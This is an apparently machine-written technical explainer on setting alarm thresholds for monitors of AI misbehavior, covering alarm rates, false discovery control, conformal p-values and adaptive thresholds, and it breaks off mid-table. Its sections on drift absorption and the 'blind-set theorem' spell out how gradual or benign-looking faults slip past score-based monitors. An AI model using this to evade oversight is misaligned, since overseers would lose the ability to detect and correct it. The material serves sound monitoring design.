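# Setting Alarm Thresholds for AI Misbehavior Monitors: Fixed Alarm Rates and Calibrated Detection

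## What an alarm rate is made of

A misbehavior monitor checks an AI model's work for signs that the model is doing something it should not, such as helping a user break into a server or cheating on tests of code it wrote. The monitor scores each item and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. A person then reads the transcript, or the operator cuts off the session. The alarm rate is the share of all checked items that set off an alarm, rightly or wrongly.

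An alarm rate of 1% often reflects how the operator set the threshold rather than how the model behaved. If the operator sets the threshold so that the highest-scoring 1% of items always raise an alarm, the alarm rate is 1% every day, whether the model misbehaves constantly or does nothing wrong. Other ways of setting the threshold let the number of alarms vary with the amount of misbehavior, or limit how many of the alarms are false. Some of these are decades-old statistical methods.

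### From a score to an alarm

Monitors differ mainly in what they take as input. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers the model computes internally as it handles each token (a word or piece of a word). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, attached to a large language model from Reflection AI. At every token, the probe combines the current activations with a running summary of the conversation so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, which can be halfway through a user's request.

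The same team compared its probe with language-model judges. A judge is a general-purpose model that is prompted with a policy and a piece of the transcript and replies with a verdict, in this case a whole number from 0 to 100. Because the scores are whole numbers, many items share the same score. Lowering the threshold by one point can therefore add many alarms at once, and the operator may be unable to hit the intended rate.

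Other judges only answer yes or no. Such a judge still has an implicit threshold, but the operator can shift it only by changing the prompt or the model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as yes-or-no judges. When required to quote evidence for each accusation, the judges missed fewer explicit safety violations but flagged many more harmless answers. Models that missed less misbehavior also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates.

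A monitor can also work without examples of misbehavior. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compute the mean and standard deviation of an agent's activations over its successful runs. They score each step of a new run by its distance from that mean and give the run the score of its most unusual step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use an estimated probability that the output is safe, so their alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. The argument is the same for either direction, and from here on a high score means suspicion.

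The definition of an item matters because a transcript with many scored steps has many chances to set off an alarm. Gao (2026) calculates the effect in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If each of ten harmless steps independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. In the examples below, an item is a whole transcript, which the monitor flags at most once.

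### The rates and how they fit together

For example, a monitor might read 10,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain misbehavior. It flags 100 transcripts, and 40 of those contain misbehavior. These counts are enough to define six rates.

| Rate | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all transcripts that are misbehavior | 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Alarm rate | share of all transcripts that the monitor flags | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
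| True positive rate (TPR), or power | share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags | 60 / 9,950 = 0.6% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are real misbehavior | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | share of alarms that are false | 60 / 100 = 60% |

The phrase "false alarm rate" is common in this literature but best avoided. Schirmer et al. and Yang et al. use it to mean the FPR, but a casual reader can easily take it to mean the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the FPR is 0.6%, while 60% of alarms are false.

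The alarm rate follows from three of the others. Misbehaving transcripts are a fraction of the total equal to the prevalence, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The benign transcripts are the rest, and the monitor flags a share of those equal to the FPR. Adding the two kinds of alarm gives

alarm rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

With the numbers above, the alarm rate is 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.00603, or 1%. Precision is the first term divided by the sum.

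An operator watching a deployed model sees only the alarm rate, which is the left side of this equation. A model that never misbehaves would produce the same 1% alarm rate if the monitor's FPR were 1%. To calculate the prevalence from the alarm rate, the operator needs outside estimates of both the TPR and the FPR.

The FDP of a set of alarms is V/R, where R is the number of alarms and V is the number of false ones, and it counts as zero when R is zero. Finding it requires checking every alarm in the set. No useful rule can keep it below a limit every time, because a single alarm in a batch with no misbehavior makes it 100%. A rule can limit its average, however. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure.

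That convention for empty batches carries a good deal of weight. Because of it, the FDR splits into two factors:

FDR = (chance of at least one alarm) × (average share of false alarms, given at least one).

In a clean world, meaning one with no misbehavior, any alarm is false, so the right-hand factor is 1 whatever the rule. The FDR then equals the left-hand factor, the chance of raising any alarm, and the only way to keep the FDR low is to keep that chance low.

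Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to AI systems in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. Their discoveries are claims about a model's behavior, for instance that more than 20% of its summaries of famous novels run past 100 words. They call the FDR "similar in spirit to precision", which is fair as long as one remembers that the FDR is an average. When there is no misbehavior to find, a rule that holds the FDR at 10% can raise no alarms on nine days out of ten and only false ones on the tenth.

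### Three rules on the same transcripts

There are three broad ways to choose a threshold. One is fixed-fraction flagging, which ranks transcripts by score and flags a set share from the top. It suits a team with limited reviewer time, and Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

A fixed-FPR rule starts from benign transcripts instead. The operator finds the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed and uses it as the threshold for every transcript. Alfano and colleagues set their main threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. Naagarajan and Streif allow their monitor to flag 10% of good runs.

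An FDR rule limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The threshold depends on the scores in the batch, and it drops when many of them are far higher than benign transcripts would produce. The best-known method of this kind is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The table compares the fixed-fraction rule with the fixed-FPR rule on 10,000 transcripts. The fixed-FPR monitor has a TPR of 80% throughout, and its counts are expected values.

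| Misbehaving transcripts | Flag the top 1% | Fix the FPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 alarms, all false | about 100 alarms, all false |
| 50 (0.5%) | 100 alarms, 40 real if the monitor catches 40 | about 140 alarms, 40 real |
| 500 (5%) | 100 alarms, at most 100 real | about 495 alarms, 400 real |

With the top 1% flagged, every row has 100 alarms, so the operator can't use the number of alarms to tell which row the model is in. In the bottom row, even a monitor that ranks the transcripts perfectly would miss 400 of the 500 bad ones, because it can flag only 100.

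With a fixed FPR, the number of alarms changes with prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the rule flags 40 bad transcripts and 1% of the 9,950 benign ones, for a total of 139.5. At 5%, it flags 400 bad transcripts and 95 benign ones, for a total of 495. With no bad transcripts, the expected count is 100. Whether a rise from 100 to 140 indicates misbehavior depends on how much the number of false alarms varies. If the transcripts are independent and the FPR is 1%, the count with no bad transcripts has a standard deviation of about 10, and 140 alarms would be a clear sign of misbehavior. But if the FPR on that day's benign traffic is 1.4%, a model that never misbehaves would also produce about 140 alarms.

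In the clean world, both rules give about 100 alarms, all false, so an observer who saw only that batch could not tell which rule the operator was using.

An FDR rule with a limit of 10% should instead raise no alarms in at least nine out of ten clean batches. If a batch has 50 bad transcripts and the monitor catches 40, it can raise only about four false alarms and stay near the limit. That is an FPR of roughly 0.04%, far stricter than 1%. If the batch has 500 bad transcripts and the monitor catches 400, it can raise about 44 false alarms, an FPR of nearly 0.5%. The rule allows about ten times as many false alarms in the second case because the monitor catches ten times as many bad transcripts.

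These numbers assume a monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts at such low false positive rates. A weaker monitor under the same rule would flag fewer transcripts, perhaps none. When an FDR rule flags nothing, the model may be clean, or the monitor may be too weak to detect its misbehavior.

### The base-rate problem

The monitor in the middle row of the table catches 80% of misbehavior and flags only 1% of benign transcripts, yet about 71% of its alarms are false. Misbehavior is so rare that the 1% of benign transcripts it flags outnumber the 80% of bad ones it catches. People who judge such a test by intuition tend to overlook the effect of prevalence, also called the base rate, and this mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy.

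*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is an early statement of the problem for automated monitoring, in this case software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test probably finds the one sick person and wrongly flags around 100 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

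Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and 20 real ones, so precision falls to about 2%.

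The TPR matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with the FPR at 1 in 100,000, reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson therefore concludes that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system. He presents the frequency of intrusions as a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With ten times as many intrusions and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, five out of six alarms would still be false.

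There is less evidence on how many false alarms people will tolerate. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories. He inferred from these that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

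The same arithmetic applies to language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misconduct from the early steps of a task, considers a service where 8% of user queries are malicious. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless queries has a precision of 44%. When the benchmark's developers rescaled their test results to that prevalence, Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical cases, but about 65% of its alarms were false. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms and missed 31%. The 8% figure refers to users' requests and is only a stand-in for misbehavior by models, which may well be rarer. Naagarajan and Streif show how rarity affects a weaker monitor, with a TPR of 63% and an FPR of 10%. Its precision is 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do.

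For this reason, precision on a benchmark can be very misleading. *AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs each of its 1,505 misbehaving samples with a benign one, so its prevalence is 50%. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of almost 99% at that prevalence, but 29% at a prevalence of 0.5%. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate (one minus the TPR) and the FPR, which do not depend on prevalence.

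### Calibration sets and exchangeability

A fixed-FPR rule needs benign examples to set its threshold, and so do most FDR rules for monitors. These cannot be the examples that trained the monitor, because a monitor adapts to its training data and will usually give it lower suspicion scores than new material of the same kind. A threshold based on that data would be too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore split their clean data in two, train the scoring system on one part and keep the other, called the calibration set, for comparison. In general, a calibration set consists of items of known status, and benign items are enough for limiting false positives. To guarantee a particular TPR, the operator also needs labelled examples of misbehavior that resemble what will turn up in deployment, and those are much harder to get.

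The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and new benign items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. In other words, only chance distinguishes a harmless transcript in the calibration set from a harmless one that arrives later. A new benign transcript is then equally likely to land at any rank among the calibration transcripts. Suppose there are 999 benign calibration scores with no ties, and the threshold is the tenth highest. A new benign transcript exceeds it only if it ranks among the top ten of the thousand, which has a probability of exactly 1%. The guarantee holds for any monitor, good or bad, and requires no assumption about what misbehavior looks like.

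That 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true FPR for a particular set can be higher. Gao asks how much data an operator needs to be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 5%, assuming that the benign items are independent. The safest threshold available from the calibration scores is the highest benign score. The true FPR then exceeds 5% only if all m calibration scores fall below the level that 5% of benign items exceed, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability drops below 5% at m = 59. With fewer than 59 benign items, no threshold taken from the calibration scores can give the operator that confidence.

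The FPR depends on the traffic as well as on the monitor, so more data of the wrong kind does not help. The threshold that Alfano and colleagues calibrated at 5% flagged 5.44% of benign sessions in a test set resembling the calibration data. Those sessions were deliberately challenging, and the same threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. Their stricter threshold, calibrated at 1%, exceeded its target on 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, flagging 2% of them.

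## Theory: what a fixed alarm rate can and cannot reveal

Suppose an operator flags the k highest-scoring transcripts in each day's batch. The number of alarms is then k, whether the model misbehaves in every transcript or in none. By Bayes' rule, learning this number should not change anyone's beliefs about how common misbehavior is. A longer record doesn't help, because the number is the same every day. A better monitor doesn't help either, because it changes which transcripts raise alarms but not how many.

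A threshold that stays put is different. If the operator knows the monitor's TPR and FPR at that threshold, they can solve the alarm-rate equation for the prevalence:

prevalence = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use for language-model judges. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and an alarm rate of 1.395%, the estimator gives a prevalence of 0.5%.

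The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the monitor detects defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers a judge that catches roughly a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's conversations. If that judge flags one item in ten, the true share of defects could be from 29% to 56%, though this range is only an order-of-magnitude illustration. If the judge flags nothing, the formula cannot correct for the defects it missed.

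With top-k flagging, the formula fails even for an excellent monitor, because the TPR and FPR change with prevalence while the share of transcripts flagged stays fixed. A monitor that ranks transcripts perfectly and flags the top 1% has an FPR of 1% when there is no misbehavior. At a prevalence of 5%, its FPR is zero and its TPR is 20%.

The cutoff score can show a change that the alarm count does not. If the hundredth-highest score was 0.62 last week and is 0.91 today, something has changed, but the operator will notice only if they record the cutoff. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that selection under a fixed budget uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every positive score in a batch would produce the same alarms.

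The reviewers' findings also help. If 40 of 100 flagged transcripts turn out to be bad, the batch contains at least 40 bad ones. How many slipped through is harder to say. Gulati and Wunder give an identity for the share of misbehavior among the items nobody reviewed:

residual risk = prevalence × (1 − TPR) / (1 − share reviewed).

With a prevalence of 0.5%, a TPR of 80% and 1% of items reviewed, the residual risk is about 0.1%. But this calculation depends on the prevalence, so the operator can't work out the residual risk from the flagged items alone.

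### A system that alerts on the top 1%

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) describes a fixed alarm rate used outside AI safety, to detect early signs of failure in the graphics processors (GPUs) of a computing centre in Göttingen. Each detector scores one-hour windows of measurements, and the highest-scoring 1% trigger alerts. With 8,000 windows, each detector raises 80 alerts, and it would have raised 80 even if no GPU had failed. The published results show this total for all six combinations of detector and input data, although the alerts are grouped differently. One combination has 17 runs of alerts averaging 4.7 windows, and another has 10 runs of 8.

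This was sensible because they lacked precise failure labels, and giving every detector the same number of alerts let them compare detectors without tuning each threshold by hand. They compared the detectors on timing. Their best detector gave its first alert an average of seven windows before an event, against two when the same method used only GPU data.

However, most of these "events" were also defined by a percentile, as runs of at least three windows in which a measure of instability exceeded its own 99th percentile. About 1% of windows exceed that level by construction, so the number of events is weak evidence of how unstable the GPUs were. The team examined five logged GPU failures separately.

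Standard software can create the same confusion. The isolation forest in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a "contamination" setting, where the user chooses what share of the training data should count as outliers. The software sets the threshold to produce that share, so the share of outliers in the training data is just the user's setting. The threshold then stays fixed, so the share in later data can vary.

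### Thresholds that follow a target rate

Many monitors run continuously and have no batch to rank. The operator can still aim for a target alarm rate α by adjusting the threshold after every item. Let q(t) be the threshold at item t, and let alarm(t) be 1 if that item raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(alarm(t) − α),

where η is a step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet item lowers it by 0.0005, so one alarm balances 99 quiet items. A team that resets its threshold to the same percentile at every checkpoint of a training run is using a coarse version of this rule.

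The method comes from forecasting. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts a confidence level so that prediction ranges miss the true value at a chosen rate even when the data distribution changes. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) applies the update directly to the threshold, as above, under the name quantile tracking.

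Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on stock-market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a non-adaptive method repeatedly missed the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive method's miss rate stayed near the target. This steadiness is desirable in a forecast, but in a misbehavior monitor it would mean that a surge in misbehavior raised the alarm rate only briefly.

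Forecasters also eventually find out which of their predictions were wrong, but monitors usually operate without that feedback. The rule therefore counts every alarm, whether correct or not. This holds the alarm rate at α, while the FPR can be anything up to roughly α. For example, if α is 1% and caught misbehavior makes up 0.4% of traffic, the threshold rises until false alarms make up only the remaining 0.6%.

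The proof that the rate returns to α takes one line of algebra. Add up the updates from item 1 to item T. Each intermediate threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (number of alarms − αT).

Dividing by ηT gives

average alarm rate − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT).

If the threshold stays within a bounded range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. Bounded scores keep the threshold in range, because it falls when it is above every possible score and nothing raises an alarm, and rises when it is below every possible score and every item does. This is true wherever the scores come from, so a fault of any shape leaves the long-run alarm rate at α, as long as it doesn't push the scores up or down forever.

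If scores lie between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, the number of alarms is always within 21 of αT. Over a million items with α = 0.01, the monitor will raise between 9,979 and 10,021 alarms, whether or not the model misbehaves.

A rule can achieve the correct long-run alarm rate without looking at the scores. For example, raising an alarm on every hundredth transcript gives a rate of exactly 1%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove the equivalent for forecasts in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. They construct a method that always predicts either no outcome or every possible outcome, and its long-run coverage is exactly on target.

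Holding the count so close to its target also makes the threshold less accurate. On stable, clean traffic, a perfectly placed fixed threshold would give about 10,000 alarms per million items, with a standard deviation of about 100. The adaptive rule allows a deviation of only 21, so it must keep moving the threshold away from its correct value to cancel out chance runs of alarms.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this loss of performance on stable data is avoidable. They require the error rate over T steps to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every data sequence. For β up to 1/2, some algorithm can meet this requirement and still match, to within an order of magnitude, the performance on stable data of a method without it. Above 1/2, the worst-case number of departures from an ideal rule grows at least as fast as T^β.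 A constant step size corresponds to β = 1. Steps that shrink over time can let the threshold settle, but they also make it slower to follow real changes.

### What a fault leaves in the alarm count

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) uses the same cancelling sum to calculate how many extra alarms a fault can cause. It compares two copies of the adaptive monitor that receive the same random scores, except that from some moment on, every score in the second copy is higher by δ. The second copy raises more alarms until its threshold has also risen by about δ, after which the two behave alike. By the equation above, raising the threshold by an extra δ takes δ/η extra alarms. The actual number of extra alarms is within one of δ/η, and is exactly δ/η if δ is a whole multiple of η.

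With α = 0.01, η = 0.05 and δ = 1, a lasting fault causes 20 extra alarms in total, whether it lasts a month or ten years. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the alarm rate jumps from 1% to about 9% when the shift happens, and someone watching closely then could well notice. But someone who checks only the total after a million items would see about 10,020 alarms instead of the expected 10,000.

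A steady drift avoids even the initial burst. If the scores rise by c per item, the threshold must rise equally fast to keep up. It moves by η × (alarm rate − α) per item on average, and setting this equal to c gives

alarm rate = α + c/η.

If scores rise by c = 0.0001 standard deviations per item, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate is 1.2% instead of 1%. After 100,000 items, the scores have risen by 10 standard deviations. A threshold frozen at the start would then flag nearly every item, while the adaptive monitor still flags 1.2%. Its threshold fails to keep up only when c reaches η(1 − α), here 0.0495 per item, and the alarm rate then goes to 100%.

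The alarm rate of an adaptive monitor carries some information about an ongoing drift, provided that the operator judges it against the right standard deviation and benign traffic isn't drifting too. Over 10,000 items, a drift that raises the rate from 1% to 1.2% adds 20 alarms to the usual 100. If alarms were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 10, and 20 extra would be suggestive at best. But the adaptive rule offsets excess alarms, so its counts vary less than that. Atarmla's approximate formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 for normally distributed scores, which makes 20 extra alarms stand out clearly.

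Atarmla checked these results in simulations with α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and normally distributed noise. Shifts of 0.5 to 3.0 produced exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alarms in all 50 repetitions. For a shift of 0.53, which isn't a multiple of η, the count was 10 or 11. At five drift speeds, the alarm rate matched the formula to four decimal places.

Another simulation added a second detector to flag unusual alarm rates, judged against the variation expected if alarms were independent. Detection depended much more on how fast a fault grew than on its final size. When the drift raised the alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points, the detector caught 3% of faults that grew to 4 standard deviations and 12% of those that grew to 16. When the drift was fast enough to raise the rate by 3.5 points, it caught every fault of both sizes.

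These simulations use artificial scores, so they confirm the algebra but don't test whether real monitor scores behave this way. The results for shifts and drifts assume independent noise from one fixed distribution and a fault that raises every score by the same amount. Misbehavior by a language model may instead appear as a few terrible transcripts among thousands of ordinary ones. If those transcripts score far above the threshold and make up less than α of the traffic, the monitor keeps flagging them. The number of alarms stays near its target because fewer benign transcripts are flagged, so reviewers would find the problem by reading the flagged transcripts, not by counting alarms.

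Slow faults can be hard to catch even when the detector doesn't adapt. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Below a certain drift speed, the detectors almost never caught the corruption, and slightly above it they almost always did. At one drift speed, a one-legged robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. Hong's detectors compared each reading with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so an adapting threshold can't explain the missed detections, although Atarmla cites them as an example of the same absorption.

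### Faults that look like benign change

Atarmla's blind-set theorem limits what any rule that uses only the scores can detect, including rules more sophisticated than the adaptive threshold. It treats the scores as the sum of a benign drift μ, a possible fault θ and random noise. The operator names a class of benign drifts that the monitor must tolerate. For every drift in that class, the probability that the rule declares a fault when there is none must be at most α. This α is the chance of one wrong verdict on the whole record, not a share of items.

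Now suppose the fault equals the difference between two tolerated drifts, θ = μ′ − μ″. The theorem states that when the benign drift is μ″, the rule detects this fault with probability at most α. The proof has two steps:

1. With benign drift μ″ and fault θ, the scores are μ″ + θ + noise, which equals μ′ + noise.
2. A fault-free record with the tolerated drift μ′ has exactly the same distribution, so the rule declares a fault with probability at most α in both cases.

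A rule that ignored the scores and declared a fault at random with probability α would do as well.

For example, an operator might tolerate drift of up to 0.0001 per item in either direction. A fault that adds 0.0002 per item while benign scores fall by 0.0001 per item produces a net rise of 0.0001 per item, which the monitor must tolerate. After 100,000 items, the fault has added 20 units to the scores. In general, if the monitor must tolerate all drifts up to some speed, its blind set contains every fault up to twice that speed, however large the fault grows.

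This is a worst case, because the faster faults stay hidden only if benign traffic happens to move in the opposite direction. A fault of 0.0001 or less can stay hidden without this, because it looks like a tolerated drift.

The step size can determine how much drift an operator tolerates, even if nobody chose that amount. If an operator regards any alarm rate within 0.2 percentage points of 1% as normal, then with η = 0.05 the adaptive monitor can follow drifts of up to 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per item without its alarm rate leaving that range. If the operator also requires that no further check raise an alarm during such drifts, faults of up to 0.0002 per item can go undetected by every check. The operator can drop this second requirement. They can also use evidence other than the scores, which the theorem doesn't cover, for example by having people read a random sample of transcripts.

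Another option is to compare new scores with a fixed set of old ones. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that when a method ranks each new score among all earlier ones, scores from after a change enter the pool and make later ones look typical. A fixed reference set prevents this. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also keep the reference set fixed, and they correct for the dependence that comes from reusing it. Atarmla objects that a fixed reference set flags every change as suspicious. For example, the alarms will go off if users start asking longer questions and benign scores rise.

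### The case for a review budget

Flagging a fixed number of items still has advantages. Review time is limited, and *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a wrong answer below the review cutoff stays exposed to users. A team that can read 100 transcripts a day gains little from a rule that sometimes produces 495 alarms, because it can still read only 100 of them and should choose those by rank. A fixed workload also makes it easier for managers to hire and schedule reviewers. Ranking needs no calibration set, and if a change in traffic raises every score equally, the same 100 transcripts stay on top.

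A team with a fixed review budget should compare monitors at that budget. Gulati and Wunder compared a probe on a model's activations with the model's own yes-or-no judgment of its answer, using three open language models on mathematics problems. Reviewers who could check 5% of answers would find 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors with the probe's ranking, depending on the model and problem set.

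AUROC, a common summary measure, would have hidden part of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors caught across all review budgets from 0% to 100%. It therefore gives an 80% budget as much weight as a 5% budget. In one of their six comparisons, AUROC showed no clear difference between the two methods, yet the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget.

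Some authors use "budget" for a limit on false positives. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors of industrial sabotage on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real sodium test facility. It used what Blakely calls "a false-alarm rate a control room could staff", including a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Detectors that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the other, but their alarm rates did not carry over. This supports limiting the number of alarms directly, because a workload predicted from a simulator may be badly wrong for a real plant.

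Ranking doesn't necessarily put the worst cases first, because most monitors score how likely misbehavior is rather than how much harm it would do. Park and colleagues compared two rankings on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other by a mix of risk, severity and ease of correction. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is close to the minimum possible. But after the reviews and any corrections that the available evidence allowed, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the risk ranking and 72% under the mixed one. The errors were artificial and the benefit came from easily corrected ones, so this doesn't show that the mixed ranking would catch more serious misbehavior.

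### A ceiling or a quota

All these arguments support an upper limit on alarms, but none requires the operator to reach it every day. Gulati and Wunder encounter the same distinction when they use a budget to decide which questions a model should answer again. An ideal selector never sends back a question whose answer a second attempt would make worse if the budget is only an upper limit, but it may have to if it must use the whole budget.

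For a monitor, a ceiling means that an item goes to review only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold and is among the top k. Suppose the threshold has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, and reviewers can read 100 of each day's 10,000 transcripts. On a day with no bad transcripts, about 10 exceed the threshold. With 50 bad transcripts, about 50 exceed it, and with 500 bad ones, about 410 do. In that last case reviewers still get only 100, but the operator should record that 410 exceeded the threshold. If the operator records only the number reviewed, the count will be 100 on every day above the ceiling, and it again won't show how bad the problem is.

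On the clean day, the reviewers also have time for 90 more transcripts. Under a quota, they would read the 90 with the next-highest scores, but under a ceiling they could read 90 chosen at random from the day's traffic. The random sample gives an estimate of prevalence that doesn't depend on the monitor. At a prevalence of 0.5%, one day's sample would usually contain no misbehavior, but a month of samples would contain about 13 cases.

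## Theory: limiting the share of false alarms with conformal p-values

Neither a quota nor a ceiling limits the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example, with an FPR of 1% and misbehavior in 0.5% of transcripts, about 71% of alarms were false. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can't predict that share. Madras and colleagues also measured false discovery rates between 40% and 95% for systems that use a language model to look for patterns in another model's behavior, with no statistical control on what they report.

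A rule that limits the FDR compares each new score with benign calibration scores to get a p-value. It then uses all the p-values in the batch to set how small a p-value must be to raise an alarm.

### From ranks to p-values

A p-value measures how surprising an observation would be if nothing unusual were going on. Statisticians call the assumption that nothing unusual is going on the null hypothesis, or the null. Here the null is that a transcript is benign. With n benign calibration transcripts, the conformal p-value of a new transcript is

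p = (1 + number of benign calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

For example, if 9 of 999 calibration transcripts score at least as high as the new transcript, the new transcript's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. If none do, its p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with that calibration set.

This is a valid p-value because exchangeability makes a new benign transcript equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, counted from the highest score. Without ties, its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1. For any level α, then,

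P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The 1 in the numerator of the p-value counts the new transcript itself. Without it, a transcript that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, as if no benign transcript could ever score so high. In fact a benign transcript does so with probability 1/(n + 1).

Flagging every transcript with a p-value of at most 0.01 is the same as the fixed-FPR rule described earlier. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of benign transcripts rank that high. It is not the probability that the transcript is benign, which also depends on the prevalence of misbehavior.

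The formula counts tied scores against raising an alarm, so ties can make the p-value too large but never too small. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor can miss many more cases when the scores come from a language-model judge, which uses few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was malicious. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10. With 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target FPR of 1%, the conformal rule applied to GPT-4o's scores flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56% of the unwanted ones. The next lower threshold would have caught 89% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails.

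Averaging three randomly sampled answers from GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores. The rule then caught 73% of unwanted emails at an FPR of 0.5%. With ties broken at random, the rule caught 80%, but about 17% of decisions depended on the random draw, so the same email could raise an alarm on one run and not on another.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes the p-values of m transcripts and a limit q on the FDR.

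1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ qk/m.
3. Flag the k transcripts with the smallest p-values. If no k meets the condition, flag nothing.

The condition in step 2 comes from an estimate of the share of false alarms. Suppose the operator flags every transcript with a p-value of at most t. On average, at most mt benign transcripts will meet that cutoff by chance. If k transcripts meet it in total, the share of false alarms is roughly mt/k or less. Setting t to p(k) and requiring mt/k to be at most q gives p(k) ≤ qk/m. The procedure therefore flags as many transcripts as it can while keeping the estimated share at or below q.

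Here is a batch of ten transcripts with q = 10%.

| k | p(k) | Limit, qk/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 to 10 | 0.31 or more | 0.07 to 0.10 | no |

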